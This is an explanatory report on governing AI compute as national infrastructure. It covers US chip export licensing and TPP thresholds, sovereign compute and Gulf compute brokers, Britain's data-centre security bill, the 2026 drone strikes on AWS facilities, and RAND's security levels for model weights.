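# Governing compute as national infrastructure: export controls, sovereign compute and compute brokers

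## Why governments want control of AI computing power

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. Since October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, governments have treated these chips and data centres as strategic assets. The US government requires licences to export the most powerful chips. Other governments pay for data centres in their own countries, and a few states, especially in the Gulf, buy American chips to sell access to them.

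Governments want control of AI computing power partly because so much money is being spent on it. In 2026 the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on clusters of AI chips, about 2% of US gross domestic product, and companies and governments worldwide will put almost $1 trillion into data centres. These figures come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The paper argues that the countries that host the new data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it, so democracies should be the first to host them. Governments also have a safety motive, because knowing who holds large amounts of compute gives them some idea who could build a dangerous system, and perhaps a way to stop them.

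### Chips, clusters and how to count them

An AI chip, also called a GPU or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples, and puts the price at tens of thousands of dollars per chip. Most of the numbers below are public estimates from Epoch AI, a research group. A cluster is many AI chips linked to work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, with the power supply, cooling and network cables that keep them running.

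Clusters are used for training and inference. In training, the chips process a huge body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Inference is running the finished model for users. Thousands of chips constantly exchange results during training, so they usually sit close together, and Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as very hard to move once it has a site. Inference runs around the clock, and an operator can copy the model to many places, preferably near its users.

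IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. Limiting the number of chips a country can buy therefore restricts the largest source of growth, but the country can still use better chips and train for longer.

Counting chips is the simplest way to measure computing capacity but also the most misleading, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Builders and utilities tend to measure capacity in megawatts instead. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, computing power equal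 to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a capital cost of $35 billion.

That comparison uses the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as a number of H100s. To calculate it, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

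US export law uses another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each value the chip handles, and halving it usually doubles the number of operations the chip can perform per second. A chip that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,000 trillion 8-bit ones, has a TPP of 8,000 either way. TPP and H100-equivalents are both calculated from the manufacturer's specifications, and chips often run slower on real workloads.

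### From design to electricity

American companies lead in AI chip design. Nvidia is the best known, but AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and Huawei leads in China. Google's chips have become a large business. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

Almost none of these designers makes its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC does the vast majority of fabrication, the printing of circuits onto silicon, and it depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the global hardware supply chain fragile because almost all the compute behind notable AI models comes from chips made by one foundry.

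The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the market for this memory, according to Metavert's *AI Chips*. TSMC also handles the next step, advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats fabrication, packaging and memory as separate constraints because a shortage of any one holds up the finished product. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, Epoch AI found, while the processor's share stayed at 13–14%.

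Manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers. Trade in these servers grew so large that in late 2025 the United States imported more goods from Taiwan than from China for the first time in decades, according to Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China*.

The last requirement is a site with electricity, where the scarce resource is time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of data centres in different countries and found that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American facility more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its value. Doubling the facility's electricity price would cost less. Most of the money goes on computing equipment that costs about the same everywhere, so a country gains more from quick permits and grid connections than from cheap power.

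No country, including the United States, controls the whole chip supply chain. China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to a shock in semiconductor supply at 2.7 times that of the United States.

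### Why compute is easier to govern than software

AI developers need chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutions, argued that compute is the input governments can most readily control. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can share at almost no cost, while chips are physical objects. The paper argued that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few suppliers make it. A government could use these four properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources towards some projects over others, and enforce rules. All four have held up to some degree, though not equally well.

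Compute is detectable because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the construction of these facilities through satellite images and permits. It is harder to establish what the chips are used for. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of the policy proposals, Ansari (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for the method. Software that classifies workloads has reached 95% accuracy, but only on cooperative systems. Its accuracy drops when a developer splits training across several providers, and nobody has tested it systematically against operators who disguise their work.

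There is also a lot of compute outside the giant sites. Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts their combined capacity at about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Satellites are good at finding new sites on the scale of New Carlisle but much less useful for finding the rest.

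Excludability means that a seller can prevent a buyer from using a chip by refusing to hand it over. Diversion and remote access both undermine this. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that the rules do not allow. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Remote access is the use of chips over a network without possessing them. Epoch AI excludes rented chips located outside China from its estimate, and notes that US export rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent them as of April 2026. A ban on chips also does not stop someone from copying the weights of a model trained elsewhere, and so skipping the step that needs the most compute.

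Legislators can write a compute threshold into a rule because operations per second are easy to specify and compare. But operations per second are only a proxy for what a cluster can do, and they are becoming a less accurate one. Inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which a count of operations ignores. Using an index that included both, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. Better algorithms widen the gap further. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. A threshold that catches only the strongest systems this year may therefore miss equally capable ones later.

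The reported numbers also need checking, but nobody yet checks them independently. Ansari reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on companies' own figures for the compute they use in training.

Of these properties, concentration of supply has held up best. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and around 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Chip design has become less concentrated now that Google and Amazon sell capacity on their own chips, but TSMC makes those chips too. Ansari warns that the concentration will not last, and that governance features built into chips could take four years to develop and another four to spread, by which time other manufacturers may have caught up. That is a fair worry about the 2030s, though current figures give it little support.

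Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. A small, specialised model can be dangerous without using much compute, and controls give the countries they target a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain. Controls could also expose private or commercial information and concentrate power in whoever runs them. The paper therefore recommends exempting small-scale computing from controls.

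### Where the compute is and how fast it grows

Using customs records and data on China's own production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the remaining 18% or so in all other countries combined. The American lead is growing. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the data (何, 2026). China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18% according to the same report, but many of those chips are weaker models.

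Rich allies of the United States have surprisingly little AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined have less computing power than New Carlisle, and they found no major operational concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. South Korea's lack is striking because it makes the memory for other countries' chips.

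The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The computing power of the largest single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count. Leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of Elon Musk's AI company, would have 1.4 million in 2026.

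Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A cluster that made up 1% of the stock at the start of that year would have made up about a third of a percent by the end, even if all its chips still worked. This growth is a problem for any government that plans to buy a national cluster once and then run it for years.

Location is also different from ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter, some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to the estimates behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The owner is often not the user. A chip can be located in Finland, belong to an American company and be used by a bank in Brazil, and each of the three governments has a different kind of control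 over it.

### Supplier, host and customer

A supplier state is home to companies that design or make the chips, the machines that produce them, or the memory they use. Its main power is to refuse a sale. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are all suppliers, but a company can be based in one country and produce in another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory holds one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its own companies and four on its territory. They stress that neither a company's headquarters nor its production site gives a government control by itself. An Nvidia chip is an American product under American export law, but it is made in a Taiwanese factory that the US government does not run.

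A host state has the data centres on its territory, so its courts have jurisdiction over them and it can tax them, inspect them or cut their power. But it usually cannot replace the chips, and a foreign company may hold the passwords. Cruzes separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to see what a system is doing and change it). A host state gets legal sovereignty more easily than operational sovereignty.

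In a customer state, the government or the country's companies and researchers rent compute wherever it is located. This takes the least money and time, but leaves the state most exposed to another government's decisions.

Many governments want to host AI computing capacity rather than just buy access to it, a goal they usually call sovereign compute. The term means AI computing capacity that a government funds or hosts to depend less on foreign suppliers. A state that builds its own data centre no longer needs a foreign cloud company's permission to use it, but it will still need a foreign supplier's permission to buy the next generation of chips.

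A compute broker is a state or company that acquires or hosts AI chips and sells their use to others. Cheap energy gives a broker only a limited advantage. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, uses a trade model covering 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between them, because hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price. Modest frictions over regulation, finance or trust can wipe out that advantage. Buyers need a seller with enforceable data rules, dependable power contracts and a political alignment they can accept.

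Speed also matters, and the United Arab Emirates does very well on it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank it with the United States at the top of their list of places to build, but in their model it falls to fourth if war in the Middle East delays its projects by a year and a half.

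## Data centres as protected infrastructure

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems a country cannot do without for long, such as the power grid and the water supply. A state that gives data centres this status may promise operators help in an emergency, require them to meet security standards and report failures, or give them priority for land and electricity. These are separate decisions, and Britain has made them one at a time, starting with the easiest.

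### Britain: support first, duties later

The UK government added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition in almost a decade. In its announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the government promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to security agencies, and coordination with the emergency services after an incident. The status covers both the buildings and cloud operators such as Amazon and Microsoft.

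None of this obliged operators to do anything. In its policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, the government acknowledged there were still no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience. To illustrate the danger, the paper cites a heatwave in July 2022 that caused two data centres serving a hospital trust to fail, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals.

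The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create the missing duties for data centres whose computing equipment is rated at 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if the owner uses the site only for its own needs. At New Carlisle's ratio of chips to power, a megawatt runs about 600 H100-equivalents, so the bill would cover sites far smaller than the giant AI data centres. Operators would have to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks and keep the service running. Ofcom could enter premises, interview staff and impose daily fines. Sites that the intelligence services run, or that handle secret government data, would be exempt.

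An operator would have 24 hours after learning of a serious incident to send a first notice, and 72 hours to send a fuller report, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would then have to tell the customers the incident had probably harmed. The reporting duty would also cover near misses, so that the regulator could learn from attacks that almost worked.

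The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered amendments from the Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will take it up again on 7 December. Even after it passes, the duties will not take effect until secondary legislation is made, which must also define a "significant" incident. More than two years after the designation, British operators therefore have the support but not yet the obligations. A House of Lords committee complained in November that the bill sets too low a standard (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Late amendments would also let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*).

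In October 2026, Singapore's parliament passed a law under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, with fines of up to 10% of local turnover, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

### Land, permits and power

Priority for land and power comes from planning and energy policy, not from the British designation. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament, sets out that policy. Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and the government thinks it will need 6 by 2030. Local authorities in England must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centres when deciding applications. Developers can also bypass local authorities by opting into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure, where a minister decides.

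Electricity is the harder problem, since a new site can wait years for a grid connection. The government has named five AI Growth Zones, places that can support more than 500 megawatts, where data centres will get faster connections and lower bills. In October 2026, with local opposition growing, it added a voluntary Data Centre Covenant. Developers of "strategic" sites that meet tests on the environment and local skills get help connecting sooner, and "exceptionally strategic" sites may run gas turbines while they wait for a connection.

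Moving data centres up the queue makes others wait longer. Data centres already use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, and that share is expected to rise sharply as the sector grows. They also employ few people once built. A £10 billion campus planned at Blyth should create 400 permanent jobs on site. Priority does not make the power cheap either. Clark and colleagues cite a finding that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

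The American measures focus on building data centres quickly. President Biden ordered agencies in January 2025 to find federal sites for AI data centres and lease them to developers. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and issued another, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It favours AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, generators and chip plants that supply them. Agencies are to look for types of project they can exempt from lengthy environmental review, and the Interior, Energy and Defense departments are to offer land. The Energy Department then picked four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and sought private developers for them.

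The policy rests on an executive order, so a later president can revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Its reach is also limited, because most data centres are on private land, where state and local governments control zoning, and a federal permit does not provide a grid connection. Trump's permitting order sets no security standard for the data centres whose construction it speeds up, whereas the British bill would place requirements on operators.

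### The strikes of March 2026

All of these rules assume that the threats are hackers, floods and power cuts. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, something struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators, according to AWS's first account in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. Water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the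 US military.

AWS designs its network to survive the loss of a building. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that it divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other but far enough apart that one fire or power cut should not affect two of them. If one zone fails, the others take over. This protects against accidents, which seldom affect two zones at once, but the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones together, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, and customers were responsible for their own backups outside the region.

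Basic AWS services for computing, storage and databases degraded in the UAE and Bahrain. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reported that the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay and the ride-hailing app Careem went down. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and contact centre, and other large banks had interruptions. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) cautioned that nobody had established whether the AWS damage caused the banks' problems. Customers with copies elsewhere recovered fastest. The news site EnterpriseAM was back within days after moving to another AWS region and restoring missing data by hand from its own systems.

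The disruption turned out to be permanent for some customers, although early reports had called it limited. A second Bahraini zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline, and on 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) adds that most customers had already moved out by then. AWS says it is replacing the UAE equipment but has given no completion date, and it has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

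Ordinary commercial insurance excludes war, so data centre owners need separate cover. The price of that cover in the Gulf rose twentyfold, according to Semafor's *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. The same report puts active war policies in the Middle East at $50 billion. A gigawatt of AI computing costs $30–50 billion to build, so one large campus could need about as much cover as the entire region had.

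Insurers have also had to rethink how much damage a single hit can do. The modelling firm Synthetik, quoted in Global Reinsurance, finds that damage usually stays local if the building's shell holds but can spread through much of the facility if the blast gets inside. The industry consultant Lina Tayara writes in Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* that hardening, anti-drone systems and spare power can be expected to add 15–20% to the capital costs of new Gulf projects.

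Gulf governments have changed their approach less than insurers have. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE are financing overland fibre routes because five major submarine cables run close together through the Strait of Hormuz, and repair ships largely stopped work there during the war. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The UAE's planned 5-gigawatt campus remains central to its strategy, although OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, had not signed a lease by September.

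### Whether the case for Gulf data centres survives

In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, disputes the view of many people in Washington that the Gulf's investment in AI was a strategic blunder and that companies should move their work somewhere safer. He replies more fully in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), where he argues that the war left three of the Gulf's advantages intact. Gulf states invest their own money and can plan decades ahead, they have cheap energy, and they are close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A signal takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the American east coast.

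The argument about money is the strongest of the three. Gulf governments often supply the capital for projects that American companies run, which lowers the companies' risk. Brookfield, a large investor, has confirmed its $20 billion data centre partnership in Qatar. The other two arguments are weaker. Cheap energy is only a small advantage in Lokshin's trade model, and a security premium of the size Tayara expects could cancel most of it. A delay of a tenth of a second matters in a voice call but hardly matters to someone waiting for an AI agent to finish an hour's work.

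Soliman also argues that the sites can be defended. By 6 May Iran had launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles, and the defences had stopped about 95% of the drones and 93% of the missiles. Those are good rates for protecting a country, but a data centre is a large, fixed target that cannot be hidden. If each drone has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a salvo of 20 has a 64% chance of at least one hit. In addition to interception, Soliman wants governments to spread capacity over several sites and harden the buildings. He also weighs dedicated air defences for each cluster against wider national coverage, which would protect everyone but cost more and protect each site less well.

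He wrote the longer piece in May, four months before AWS admitted the permanent losses. The losses do not refute him, since most customers had moved, but they change what a sensible customer would put in the Gulf. Buying extra capacity there to run a model that also runs elsewhere is still reasonable if a Gulf government bears the war risk, but keeping the only copy of a bank's records there is not.

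Moving data centres to America would reduce the danger but not remove it. Jared Mondschein of the research organisation RAND, a former State Department official, told a Washington forum that there were also few good ways to defend privately owned sites in the United States from such attacks. Combs reports in *Tech and AI sovereignty in focus* that Mondschein's earlier discussions of data centre security had been about who might get into the buildings and misuse them, and had rarely touched on physical attack.

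### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and can remove the model's safeguards. The owner may never notice the theft, because the original is still there. Keeping copies in several countries lets a service continue if drones destroy one site, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the weights from.

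*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, sets out the best-known standard. It lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels according to the strongest attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, weeks, $10,000 |
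| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

The early steps are mostly basic security practice. A developer keeps the weights on a few monitored systems, cuts the number of staff who can access them, screens for insider threats and pays outsiders to attempt a theft. The higher levels require changes to the data centre itself. RAND recommends completely isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that lets users query a model without exposing its weights.

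It also recommends a physical limit on how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief would need more than 11 days to extract it through a connection capped at one megabyte per second, giving defenders time to notice. The text that users receive is tiny by comparison, so the cap need not slow the service much.

Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach and would take years of work and help from national security agencies to achieve. Progress since then is hard to measure from outside, because developers describe their own security and reveal little that would help an attacker. Their disclosures suggest more protection against criminals than against states. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 by introducing limits on outgoing data and requiring a second person's approval for sensitive access, but its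 standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, which are the attackers SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

Laws on critical infrastructure do little to close this gap. The British bill defines a data centre service as the building and its supporting systems, such as power, cooling and physical security. A thief who gets in through an AI developer's software may bypass everything the building's operator has a duty to protect. In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, intended for military and intelligence work. For sites abroad, the US government has mainly relied on the security conditions it attaches to chip licences.

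## How US licences on AI chip exports work

An export licence is permission from the US government to send a particular product to a particular buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues these licences and writes the rules on who needs one. Its rules for AI chips date from October 2022, and it has rewritten them several times, most recently in November 2026.

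Suppose a supplier wants to send 1,000 Nvidia H100s, made in Taiwan, to a cloud company in Shanghai. The supplier has to classify the chip, work out whether US law covers it, check the destination and the buyer, and then apply for a licence.

### Classifying the chip

Every product on the US control list has a code. Powerful AI chips have the code 3A090, and servers that contain them have the code 4A090. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip's classification has depended mainly on two numbers, its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. The formula for the first is:

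TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so their figures already include the doubling. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version of the H100 list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the values are zero. BIS counts the rate without the shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that rate by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

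Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with manufacturing processes from roughly the 16-nanometre generation or later. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of such silicon, so its performance density is about 19.4. A data centre chip falls under the controls if it fits any row of this table.

| Code | TPP | Performance density |
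|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold. The second row is meant to stop designers from avoiding the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal pieces and sold them as separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its performance density would still be 19.4 and it would still be a 3A090.a chip. The 2023 rule was less strict for the weaker chips in the 3A090.b rows, which an exporter could send to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice, unless BIS objected.

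Classification depends on the designer describing the chip honestly, and a factory often cannot tell what a customer's chip is for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) told factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data centre chip. They can set the presumption aside if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or they can show that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). In November 2026 BIS narrowed these exceptions for some designers, based on where they or their parent companies are located, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

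### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The H100s in this example might never enter the United States, but American export law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* contains the version for AI chips, which has two tests. Under the first, the product must be a controlled chip or server made with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. The second test concerns the product's destination.

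Almost every advanced AI chip meets the product test, because chip designers lay out circuits with American software and TSMC's factories contain American machines. BIS has gradually widened the destination test. The October 2022 version was aimed at China, the 2023 version added more countries and Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere, and the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the whole world. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. A chip shipped from Taiwan to France is therefore subject to US law, although the shipment needs a licence only if another rule requires one.

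The US government has power over Taiwan's factories because TSMC depends on American machines, software and customers, and could lose them if it ignored the rule. BIS has used the same method for chipmaking equipment, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), and against Chinese chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment.

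### Checking the destination and the buyer

China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, so the Shanghai sale needs a licence. Delivering the chips to the buyer's subsidiary in Singapore would need one too. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going.

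The exporter must also check the Entity List, on which BIS names companies it considers a security risk. A listed company can have subsidiaries that are not on the list. BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies in September 2025 but suspended the change about six weeks later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. The exclusion of unlisted subsidiaries matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test covers every Chinese-owned buyer. An unlisted subsidiary can still apply for chips that its listed parent could not get.

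### Applying for the licence

The exporter applies through a website run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides together with other departments. A review policy sets the officials' starting position. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. Until January 2026, a sale of H100s to Shanghai faced a presumption of denial.

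BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that. BIS now reviews licence applications for chip exports to China and Macau case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory. Some well-known chips fall within these limits and others exceed them, according to the manufacturers' specifications.

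| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

BIS evidently set the limits just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, which it names as an example along with the H200. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 and H200, is well over both limits.

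The Shanghai sale can therefore get case-by-case review only if the chips leave from the United States. If the supplier sends them straight from Taiwan, the presumption of denial still applies. The detour through the United States is meant to raise revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links it to a 25% tariff on these chips when they enter the country. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff serves as a substitute.

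BIS also considers where the company is based, with the odd result that a Chinese cloud company faces a stricter test for putting H100s in a data centre in Singapore than in one in Shanghai. BIS considers the Shanghai application on its merits but presumes it should refuse the Singapore one.

The applicant must then meet a long list of conditions. It must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from their chips. It must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking who its customers are, known as know-your-customer procedures. A cloud company must not let prohibited parties use the chips over the internet, and the applicant must give BIS a list of planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The cloud company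 must also promise not to give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory has to test a sample and confirm the specifications. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no stake in the sale. This is a good check on whether a chip is what the exporter says it is, but it doesn't cover what happens after delivery. BIS depends heavily on the Chinese buyer's descriptions for information about that.

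The volume limit allows large exports. For each chip model, the total computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received since the model went on sale, so the limit rises with every American sale. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 chips would have about 70% of the computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. BIS can still refuse any application, and it expected only about 100 more applications a year under the new policy.

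### How the thresholds changed

The first rule, in October 2022, controlled a chip only if it had what is now called a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed threshold made sense because training depends on fast links between chips, but it was easy to get round. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second, renamed the chips the A800 and H800, and sold them in China with their processing power intact.

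BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by removing the threshold for links between chips and adding one for performance density. To keep chips from reaching China through other countries, it also required licences for exports to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which then included much of Central Asia and the Gulf. The same rule introduced the headquarters test.

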